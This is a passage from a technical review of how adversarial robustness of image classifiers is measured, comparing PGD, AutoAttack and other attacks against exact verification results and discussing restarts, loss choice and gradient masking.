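| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the others. At 0.4, for example, the network classified 22.85% of the images correctly, but each of them had an adversarial example. PGD found adversarial examples for 13.09% of the images and missed the other 9.76%, so the measured robust accuracy was 60.78% when the true figure was 51.02%. If near-tight means within two percentage points, the PGD estimates are near-tight at 0.1 and 0.2 but not at 0.3 or 0.4.

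These networks were all trained for certification, but the study also computed the exact error of one adversarially trained network, a perceptron with 400 hidden units. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, PGD found an error of 9.03% and the exact error was 9.74%, so PGD missed about 12% of the breakable images. For an adversarially trained convolutional network, PGD found an error of 4.10%. The solver timed out after 20 minutes on some images, so the true error is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%. PGD missed some adversarial examples on all eleven networks in the study.

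The paper does not give the number of PGD steps or restarts used in these tests, so a weak attack may explain part of the gap. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts. They trained networks to keep a simple bound on the worst-case loss low, then verified them with the same mixed-integer method. They counted an image as broken if verification timed out, so their verified error may be slightly too high.

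For one MNIST network, PGD found errors of 3.90%, 6.12% and 10.34% at limits of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The verified errors were 4.48%, 8.05% and 14.88%, so PGD missed at most about 0.6, 1.9 and 4.5 percentage points. The network was the same each time, so differences in training cannot explain why the gap between the two figures grew. The attack was stronger than a single short run of PGD, but it could still have missed a substantial amount of error at the largest limit.

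### Where the missed examples are

PGD succeeds only if its starting point leads uphill to an adversarial example. More starting points usually do when the nearest adversarial example is close to the original image, because adversarial examples then tend to fill more of the allowed region. If the nearest one is almost at the region's edge, they may occupy only a small part of it.

Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance from each breakable MNIST image to its nearest adversarial example, then ran PGD once per image from a random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the perturbation limit. They pointed out that someone could make a network look robust to PGD, without being robust, by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the limit.

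This pattern makes some misses less serious than they look. If the closest adversarial example to an image is at a distance of 0.098 and PGD misses it when the limit is 0.1, the model is still robust on that image to changes smaller than 0.098. So a PGD result may be nearly right for a slightly smaller limit, even if it is too high for the stated one. But PGD also misses some examples well inside the limit. At the same distance, it succeeded less often on networks trained for larger limits.

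Gowal and colleagues gave an example in which PGD missed a successful attack on an image of a handwritten eight. They attacked a small convolutional network at a limit of 0.1, again using 200 steps and 10 restarts. The network still classified the worst image PGD found as an "eight". An exhaustive search found another image within the same limit that the network classified as a "two".

### Local peaks and provably closest examples

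Another way to assess an attack is to compare the distance between the original image and the adversarial example it finds with the smallest possible distance. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this on an MNIST network with just 72 hidden units. They took ten images and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine other digits, giving 90 cases. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest successful change, found an adversarial example for each case. The verifier Reluplex then searched for closer ones until the smallest distance was known to within 0.001.

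For ℓ∞ changes, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042, and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On an adversarially trained version of the network, Reluplex finished 81 cases, in which the attack averaged 0.211 and the true minimum 0.193. In both sets, the closest adversarial example was on average about 12% nearer than the one the attack found. Carlini and colleagues took this as evidence that iterative attacks are effective and that adversarial training had not merely taught the network to resist the training attack.

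In many cases, the attack fell short by more than the average. The closest example was 30% or 40% nearer than the one the attack found, because the attack had settled at a local optimum. Gradient descent could reach the closest example if it started a small step from the original image in that example's direction, but random steps did not help much. The failures also clustered by image. For one handwritten nine on the adversarially trained network, the closest examples for the various target digits were 21% to 47% nearer than the ones the attack found.

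The effect of a 12% error in distance on robust accuracy depends on how many images have their closest adversarial example just inside the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and an attack always overestimates the distance by 12%. An image whose closest adversarial example is at 0.05 still counts as broken, because the attack finds one at 0.056. If the closest example is at 0.095, the attack finds one only at 0.106, and the tester wrongly counts the image as robust.

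### Three causes of misses and how much they explain

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, identified three reasons why attacks such as PGD fail on breakable images and proposed a correction for each.

Cross-entropy loss is almost zero when the correct class has a large lead, and rounding then makes the gradient useless. Large weights can give a network such a lead without making it more robust. An attack can correct for this by targeting the second most likely class, which gives a larger loss and a usable gradient. On one undefended CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation limit of 4/255, this lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%.

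The gradient also describes the network with each ReLU on its current side of the bend, but a step may switch some units to the other side. The same problem affects max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a group. When Lee and Chandrakasan applied a single step of size 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 network, 7.7% of the ReLUs and 20.6% of the max-pooling units switched. To correct for this, they replace both functions with smooth versions when calculating the gradient, but leave the attacked network unchanged.

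The third cause is that some networks require more PGD steps. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with an unusually strong penalty on large weights, kept 7.11% accuracy after five steps but less than 0.1% after 100. To save steps, the correction starts PGD in a direction along which the gradient changes quickly.

Lee and Chandrakasan then compared plain and corrected PGD with verified results for four networks trained for certification. Both attacks used five random starts, with 50 gradient calculations on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy, so the attack figures are now upper bounds.

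| Network and limit | Plain PGD | Corrected PGD | Verified accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 54.96% | 54.09% | 52.40% | 34% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 78.96% | 77.35% | 75.81% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.76% | 51.18% | 49.80% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 23.49% | 22.86% | 22.40% | 58% |

Only the first verified figure is exact. The other three come from Tjeng and colleagues, whose solver left up to 0.36% of the images undecided. If all the undecided images are robust, the corrections closed a larger share of the gap, up to about 81% for the last network. On the MNIST network with an exact answer, the corrections left about two thirds of the gap unexplained. Lee and Chandrakasan concluded that there may be other causes, or better corrections for these three causes.

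### Larger gaps when gradients are poor

Some of the largest known gaps come from binarized networks, in which each unit outputs only 0 or 1. Verification is much faster for these networks because it becomes a pure logic problem. Attacking them with gradients is harder because each unit's output is flat almost everywhere, like Goodfellow's staircase, so PGD has to use the gradient of a smooth substitute.

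In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained the same CIFAR-10 design in four ways and computed each network's exact robust accuracy at 8/255. They also attacked each network with PGD, using the same substitute gradient as in its training.

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple substitute gradient (hard tanh) | 22.79% | 11.13% |
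| Smoother substitute (tanh) | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Substitute tuned to strengthen PGD | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Tuned substitute, plus training on examples from the verifier | 26.41% | 22.55% |

With the simplest substitute, PGD made the network look twice as robust as it was. PGD also ranked two of the networks in the wrong order. The tanh network scored slightly higher than the tuned one under attack, but its true robust accuracy was more than five points lower.

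Large gaps occur in ordinary ReLU networks as well as binarized ones. Jia and Rinard list earlier results by Xiao and colleagues, who trained such ReLU networks to have few unstable units. A small MNIST network kept 92.05% accuracy under PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.3. The verifier certified 80.68% of the images and left 1.02% undecided, so PGD overstated robust accuracy by at least 10 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 26.78%, while the verifier certified 20.27% and left 2.47% undecided, a gap of at least 4 points.

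Jia and Rinard also caution that verification of ordinary networks is not fully exact. Verifiers usually use real arithmetic, whereas computers round at every step, and researchers have used the difference to build adversarial examples for supposedly certified networks. This casts more doubt on the certificates than on the adversarial examples that attacks missed, since those can be confirmed by running the network.

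### Whether the gaps carry over

The comparisons show that PGD can miss between a tenth and two fifths of the breakable images on networks with no deliberate gradient masking. Their implications for the large, adversarially trained models that lead today's rankings are much less clear.

Even the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified, a CIFAR-10 classifier, got 72.93% of the images wrong before any attack. With perturbations of up to 8/255, PGD found a total error of 76.52%, and the true figure was between 77.29% and 77.60%. The gap was at most 1.1 points only because the network classified so few images correctly to begin with. PGD missed around a fifth of the correctly classified images that a perturbation of this size could cause the network to misclassify.

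The same miss rate would matter more for an accurate model. The leading RobustBench model has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. If that attack had also missed a fifth of the breakable images, the model's true robust accuracy would be about 71%. At the 43% miss rate from the MNIST network with a limit of 0.4, it would be about 62%. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because nobody has measured the attack's miss rate on that model.

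The miss rate may be lower on RobustBench because it uses AutoAttack, which usually finds more adversarial examples than PGD alone. The high miss rates on MNIST also occurred at perturbation limits of 0.3 and 0.4, which let an attacker turn a black pixel fairly bright grey. Adversarial training may also make PGD more reliable. When Lee and Chandrakasan tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 4/255, their corrections lowered its accuracy only from 65.58% to 64.82%.

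But that last result compares one attack with another and would not reveal examples that both miss. Exact comparisons are also mostly limited to networks that are easy to verify. Gowal and colleagues could not prove any useful bound for their adversarially trained MNIST networks in the time allowed. One had an error of 3.73% under PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.3, and its true error could have been anywhere between that and 100%. The networks with known answers may have simpler loss surfaces, on which PGD can reach the maximum more easily.

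The same bias can arise within a single network. The images on which the solver runs out of time may be those where gradients help least, so a miss rate based only on settled images could be too low. For the adversarially trained convolutional network in Tjeng and colleagues' study, 3% of the images remained undecided. PGD missed at least 3% of the breakable images, but if all the undecided images were breakable, it missed half of all breakable images.

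Modifying a network can make it easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues took an MNIST network whose true error could be anywhere from 14.36% to 30.81% and set most of its smallest weights to zero. This narrowed the range to between 15.03% and 18.26%, while the ordinary error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The result suggests that the original network's true error may be near the low end of its range, but doesn't prove it, because the modified network is a different function and may have lost some of the original's adversarial examples.

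### The range in 2026

Verifiers have improved much since these comparisons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN took first place in the annual competition for these tools. α,β-CROWN bounds each layer's output between linear functions and adjusts those functions to tighten the bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases, as a mixed-integer solver does, but it can process many cases at once on a graphics processor. It also handles networks with activation functions other than ReLU.

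One of the competition's benchmarks comes close to testing whether surviving images are truly robust. It uses two small vision transformers, image classifiers built from the same components as language models, trained on CIFAR-10 mainly with PGD. The α,β-CROWN team removed every image that PGD broke with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts or that a simple verifier certified. They kept 100 of the remaining images for each model and gave the competing tools 100 seconds per image. But the perturbation limit is 1/255, an eighth of the one used in the main robustness rankings, and the models have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

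At 8/255, the range for an ordinary adversarially trained network's robust accuracy can still be almost as wide as possible. For the one that Melis and colleagues tested in 2026, it ran from about 0 to 42%. They certified 35.84% robust accuracy for their other network, less than half of what the RobustBench leader keeps under attack.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack has grown since 2018. That year, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best result they cited for adversarial training was 47.04% under a 20-step PGD attack, a gap of 15 points. In 2026 the certified figure is 35.84% and the figure under attack is 75.28%, a gap of 39 points. The two figures belong to different models, so the gap is not an estimate of how much the attack on the leading model missed. But most of the progress in measured robustness has come from models for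 which no one can yet check the attack against an exact answer.

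## What it shows when more steps, restarts and attacks change little

Researchers often defend a measured robust accuracy by running stronger attacks and showing that it barely changes. For example, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports only a marginal drop when PGD is increased from 100 to 1,000 steps. It also reports stable results over several random restarts, and takes this as a sign that the defense has no gradient masking.

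When extra effort changes the result little, the attack may have found nearly all the adversarial examples, or the effort may have repeated an approach that cannot find the rest. More steps test whether each run had finished, and more restarts test whether other starting points give different results. A different loss or algorithm tests whether the attack was maximizing the right quantity.

### The original evidence from many restarts

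The case for trusting a plateau goes back to experiments by Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD 20 times on the same image, each time from a different random point in the allowed region. The loss rose in much the same way every time and levelled off after a few steps. They then ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, continuing every run until its loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers.

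The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the region. On the straight line between two of these end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The region therefore seemed to contain many separate loss peaks of similar height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.

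If none of 100,000 random starts reaches an unusually high peak, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to one. This is strong evidence about the few images tested, but only for PGD with that loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist.

### More steps

PGD with too few steps can stop while the loss is still rising. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give an image and an attacked version of it similar logits, the raw scores for each class. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet photographs against an attacker who could change each colour value by up to 16/255 and had to make the network predict a particular wrong class.

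Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran test code from the designers of adversarial logit pairing on the network those designers had released. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly, and with up to 1,000 steps it fell to 0.6%. The loss surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's, so PGD took longer to find an adversarial example, but it still found one. The designers accepted this result but said their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released.

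If accuracy stays flat instead, the runs have probably converged, and for standard PGD a tester can sometimes prove it. When PGD uses a fixed step size, the current point fully determines the next step, so a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same steps forever. For example, if the loss is highest at a colour value of 121 but the search moves in steps of 2 from an even number, it may alternate between 120 and 122 indefinitely.

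In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) used such cycles to stop attack runs that could no longer succeed. They attacked twelve RobustBench models with up to 1,000 steps per image. On four of the seven models for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class sibling CIFAR-100, the median surviving image entered a cycle after 33 to 40 steps. For most surviving images on those models, going from 100 to 1,000 steps could not have changed the result. A flat curve there results from how PGD works and adds no evidence of robustness. On two other models, most surviving images had not entered a cycle even after 1,000 steps.

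Convergence also doesn't make an estimate tight. One of the twelve models, a CIFAR-10 network trained with extra unlabelled images, kept 62.01% accuracy under PGD with up to 1,000 steps from a single start. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) measured 59.56% for the same network with AutoAttack, so PGD overstated its robust accuracy by at least 2.4 points. Across all twelve models, Doldo and colleagues found that PGD came within 3 points of the RobustBench figure on CIFAR-10 and within 7 points on CIFAR-100.

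Some researchers study the whole loss curve as well as the final accuracy. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) twice, once against changes of up to 0.1 and once against changes of up to 0.2. Under a 20-step attack with a limit of 0.1, the average loss of the two trained networks levelled off at similar values, 0.388 and 0.440. But with a limit of 0.2, one network kept 8.35% accuracy and the other 68.24%.

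Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably separate strong models from weak ones. The comparison supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the curves come from attacks with a limit of 0.1, where the two networks had similar accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%). But it does show that a plateau at one limit is not evidence of robustness at a larger one.

### More restarts

Suppose that a fraction p of the starting points around a breakable image leads PGD to an adversarial example. If a tester draws N starting points at random, the chance that every run fails is

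(1 − p)^N

If each restart has a probability p = 0.01 of finding an adversarial example, 1,000 restarts almost never miss. If p = 0.0001, 1,000 restarts miss about 90% of the time, and the tester needs about 30,000 restarts for a 95% chance of success.

The same formula gives an upper bound on p when every start fails. If 1,000 starts all fail on an image, then with 95% confidence p is below about 0.3%. Twenty failures put it below 14%. Three failures put it only below 63%, yet *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used three starting points per image as its stability check. The check was meant to support a comparison between two kinds of model. With restarts, the attacks succeeded more often, but the comparison came out the same way.

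A bound on p applies to one attack and one way of choosing starting points, and does not limit how many adversarial examples exist. An image may have a great many adversarial examples that PGD almost never reaches because its steps lead to other peaks.

Because p varies between images, accuracy can level off and then start falling again. Imagine a test set of 1,000 images, 500 of which are truly robust. Another 60 are breakable with p = 0.5, and 40 are breakable with p = 0.0001. The model gets the remaining 400 wrong before any attack. On average, the tester would measure:

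| Random starts per image | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% |
| 10 | 54.0% |
| 100 | 54.0% |
| 1,000 | 53.6% |
| 10,000 | 51.5% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% |

A tester who stopped at 100 starts would see a plateau four points above the true figure.

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on shrunken ImageNet pictures and then on CIFAR-10. Increasing the attack from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, then lowered it to 52.9% using 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts.

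Mosbach used only 1,000 test images, so the 52.9% has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, and part of the drop from 57.2% may come from the choice of images. Ma and colleagues later measured 54.91% with AutoAttack on what appears to be the same network. If it is the same network, the apparently stable 57.2% was at least 2.3 points too high. The remaining 2 points of the drop could be sampling error or adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

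Restarts mattered far more for two variants of adversarial logit pairing that need little computation. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to pairs of unaltered images, while logit squeezing penalizes large logits. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained MNIST networks with these methods and attacked 1,000 images at a limit of 0.3. They tried many combinations of step size and step count before adding restarts.

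| Training method | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Under the default setting of 40 small steps, logit squeezing looked 14 times as robust as it did under the strongest attack. Even the adversarially trained network lost almost five more points when the team added restarts.

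They also plotted the final losses of 10,000 attack runs per image against the network with clean logit pairing. With ten classes, the model must answer wrongly once the probability of the correct class falls below 10%. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 runs pushed it that low. The narrow range of final losses that Mądry and colleagues saw is therefore specific to the networks and images they examined, and may not hold for a new defense.

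Adversarial logit pairing did better on MNIST than on ImageNet. But Mosbach and colleagues also attacked a network that the method's designers had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The network's accuracy fell from 31.8% with the default attack to 10.0% with more and larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts.

Restarts can also make a randomized defense look weaker than it is. If a model misclassifies an unaltered image 1% of the time, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one error even if the attack does nothing. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* deals with this by estimating the probability of a correct answer instead of counting a single error as a successful attack.

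### Better starting points

Random starting points may be far apart as images and still produce almost the same network outputs. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that the outputs at random starting points were only 0.38 apart on average. They then picked a random direction in output space and took two gradient steps to move the network's output that way. The outputs at starting points chosen this way were 6.41 apart on average.

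With 20 restarts and the same total computation, the new attack lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45%. An earlier team had needed 180 restarts of ordinary PGD, with 1,000 steps each, to reach 44.51%. The new attack did slightly better with 400 gradient steps per image instead of 180,000. A tester who added ordinary restarts a few at a time might have concluded that accuracy had leveled off at 46%.

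Ma and colleagues found much larger effects when they compared attacks on 17 defenses, all at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Both PGD and the version with more diverse starts used 100 steps and five restarts. The table shows five of the defenses. The last, TRADES, is a widely used form of adversarial training.

| Defense | PGD | PGD with margin loss | Diverse starts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 50.85% | 36.46% |
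| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 44.89% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 44.73% | 36.61% |
| Sensible training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 46.32% | 34.19% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 55.07% | 54.83% | 52.54% |

Diverse starts lowered the PGD figure by 14 to 24 points on the first four defenses, but by only 0.15 points on TRADES. AutoAttack shows that the first four are much less robust than TRADES, even though TRADES looked like the weakest of the five under PGD.

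Switching the loss from cross-entropy to the margin loss changed none of these figures by more than 0.3 points. A tester who tried both losses would have got nearly the same results on four defenses whose robust accuracy was overstated by at least 25 to 37 points.

### Choosing the loss

An attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer, but "wrong" and "right" have no slope for PGD to follow. It therefore climbs a loss that stands in for the real goal. The margin loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class:

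margin loss = z_max − z_y

This margin loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong, so its global maximum is the right target, but its gradient can lead an attack away from that maximum. Ma and colleagues call one such problem imbalanced gradients. Suppose the input is a single number that starts at 0 and may move by 2 in either direction, and that the wrong class scores higher than the correct class only at the left end. Near 0, moving right lowers both scores but lowers the correct class's score faster. The margin loss therefore rises to the right, and the attack ends at +2, where the model still answers correctly. An attack that followed only the wrong class's score would have moved left and succeeded.

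For the first 20 of its 100 steps, their attack uses only one part of the margin loss, either raising z_max or lowering z_y, and alternates between the two across restarts. It then uses the full loss. On six of the 17 defenses, accuracy under this attack was more than 2 points lower than under the best of four other single attacks. For adversarial interpolation, it was 45.07%, compared with 50.85% under diverse starts.

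One cause appears to be label smoothing, which trains the network to give some probability to every wrong class. Ma and colleagues tested this by training the same architecture with and without it. For an ordinary network, label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but their attack brought it back to 0%. For an adversarially trained network, label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%. This gain disappeared under their attack, where accuracy was 44.70% without label smoothing and 44.54% with it.

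### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to choose step sizes, losses and algorithms. Each of its four attacks addresses a different way a plain PGD test can fail.

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss** adjusts the step size as it goes, so the result depends less on a setting the tester picked.
- **Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss** divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, whereas it can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. The current version aims at various wrong classes in turn.
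- **The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB)** looks for the smallest change that reaches another class, instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), its random restarts begin at half the distance of the best adversarial example found so far.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, so it can succeed where gradients mislead the other three.

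Croce and Hein ran the combination on more than 50 published models. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Many of the original tests had used PGD with settings that happened to favor the defense.

Automatic step sizes do not always help. Doldo and colleagues compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on seven CIFAR models, and fixed-step PGD left lower accuracy on five. On the network trained with extra unlabelled images, Auto-PGD left 69.35% accuracy and fixed-step PGD left 62.02%. But Ma and colleagues got 60.88% on that network using Auto-PGD with the ratio loss. Doldo and colleagues reported only marginal differences between the two losses, so some of the disagreement probably comes from how the teams set up the attack.

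### When further attacks barely change the result

For many adversarially trained models, stronger attacks have found little that AutoAttack missed. Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four parts with versions of their own attack. The result changed by at most 0.05 percentage points, or about five images in 10,000, on the eleven defenses without marked gradient imbalance, and by up to 0.40 points on the other six.

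A single attack can also produce nearly the same figure as another attack or an ensemble. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tested eight adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack, which is an ensemble, and with GAMA, a single gradient-based attack. At a perturbation bound of 8/255, accuracy on every model was lower under AutoAttack than under GAMA, by 0.19 to 0.52 percentage points. Tashiro and colleagues found similar agreement on the CIFAR-10 network they tested. A tuned version of their attack reduced accuracy to 44.00%, and an attack that aimed at each wrong class in turn reduced it to 44.03%.

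Agreement between different attacks is much better evidence than another hundred restarts of the same attack, because a different method may succeed on images where the first one fails. Ecologists use a similar idea to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count the marked ones in a second catch. If almost all of the animals in the second catch are marked, the first catch missed few.

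Estimating the number of breakable examples from the overlap between two attacks gives too low a figure if examples that evade one attack tend to evade the other. This is likely when both attacks use gradients, because adversarial examples that are hard for one to find are likely to be hard for the other too. For instance, Lee and Chandrakasan's corrected PGD still missed images that a verifier had shown to be breakable. A change of 0.05 points therefore cannot show how many examples AutoAttack and the new attack both missed.

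The agreement also comes mostly from adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary outputs, and researchers developed these attacks while testing similar models. A stable AutoAttack result is good evidence that other known attacks will not lower the figure much for a new model of this kind, but it can be almost worthless for a defense that changes what the outputs mean.

### A defense that redirects the attack

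Dummy-class defenses give a classifier an extra output for every real class, so a ten-class model has 20 outputs. During training, the network learns to classify an unaltered picture of a cat as "cat" and an attacked one as "dummy cat". When the model is in use, the program counts "dummy cat" as "cat".

In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed why AutoAttack fails here. For a model with K real classes, let z_y be the score of the correct class and z_{y+K} the score of its dummy. AutoAttack tries to make the following quantity negative:

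z_y − (highest score among all other outputs)

It can do so simply by raising the dummy's score. But the model's final answer is wrong only if

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − (highest score among the remaining outputs) < 0

Suppose an attack changes the scores to 1 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 4 for "dog". The "cat" score minus the highest other score is 1 − 5 = −4, so the attack has succeeded by AutoAttack's standard. But the model still answers "cat", because the higher of the two cat scores minus the "dog" score is 5 − 4 = 1.

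The new attack pushes down the scores of both the correct class and its dummy, giving more weight to whichever is currently higher. On a leading defense of this kind, AutoAttack left 58.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The new attack lowered this to 32.01% with 100 steps, and to 29.52% with 1,000 steps and a range of target classes. On two related defenses, accuracy fell from 50.18% to 39.83% and from 57.18% to 31.32%.

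AutoAttack did not fall short for lack of computation. It used about 4,900 steps per image, and the new attack lowered accuracy further within three. Ordinary PGD left 62.71% accuracy on the leading defense, only about four points more than AutoAttack. A tester comparing the two would have seen a modest improvement and no sign that accuracy could fall another 29 points. The attack by Ma and colleagues would probably not have exposed the error either, because its loss also counts the dummy as a wrong class. A tester could have found the error without running any attack, by comparing the loss with the rule that turns the 20 scores into an answer.

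## What tests for gradient masking can rule out

The standard attacks on dummy-class defenses failed because they optimized the wrong quantity. An attack that optimizes the right quantity can still miss adversarial examples if the model's gradients do not lead to them. This problem, called gradient masking, can make a fragile model look robust. Designers of new defenses often run a standard set of tests for it and cite the results as evidence that their robustness figures are reliable.

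### Three forms of masking

Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defense's design. They distinguish three forms and describe a way to get around each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense contains a step with no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a slightly different value usually gives the same row. The attacker runs this step unchanged when computing the model's answer, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

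Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the model. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of neurons on every run, so the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. Attackers can get around this by averaging the gradient over random draws, which also defeated the random-resizing defense, and ten draws per step were enough against pruning.

When a defense performs a long chain of computations before it classifies an image, the gradient through that chain can vanish (shrink to almost nothing) or explode (become enormous). PixelDefend, for example, first cleans each image with a generative model that has learned what ordinary images look like. Attackers can compute gradients as if the cleaning left the image unchanged, or search over different variables to avoid the long chain.

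Masking can also appear in networks with no unusual components. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary classifiers trained on voting data. These networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, which leads to the kind of rounding problem Lee and Chandrakasan described. Modifying the loss restored the gradient.

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, to find out how common the problem was. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no certificates. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partially.

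| Defense | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as quilting | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Over 95% | 55% |

The rows involve different datasets and perturbation limits, so they cannot be used to rank the defenses. The seven also include stochastic activation pruning, which its designers had tested only with single gradient steps and which fell to 0%, and a detector of adversarial examples, which fell to 5%. The attack on Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model, succeeded only partially.

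The two defenses without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not lower the accuracy under attack that their designers had reported. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced this accuracy from about 50% to 30% at the same perturbation limit. The designers had trained the combined model against an attack that the encoding weakened, so training did not prepare it for a strong one.

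### Five checks and how a masked model can pass them

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking. Most are based on the idea that giving an attacker extra options should not make a well-run attack succeed less often. If it does, the attack has missed adversarial examples.

PGD should break more images than an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. If the single step breaks more, PGD has probably got stuck. But when masking hinders both attacks, PGD can still break slightly more images. A very large lead for PGD is also suspicious. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a network trained only against single-step attacks. It kept 77.0% accuracy after a single step of 8/255 and 0.0% after PGD. The network passed the check by a huge margin, although the gradient at the original image was almost useless for finding adversarial examples.

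White-box attacks should likewise succeed more often than black-box attacks, which do not use the model's gradients. Some black-box attacks query the model and observe its outputs. Others, called transfer attacks, build adversarial examples on a different model and try them on the target. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed this check in its designers' own experiments. Its accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack, so the white-box figure was at least 13 points too high.

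A model with masked gradients can pass these tests if the black-box attack is weak. Transfer attacks depend on how similar the target is to the model used to make the adversarial examples, and they can fail on a target with no robustness. Uesato and colleagues showed this with a defense that uses a neural network to remove adversarial noise. Its accuracy was 75% on transferred examples and 0% under PGD on the whole system.

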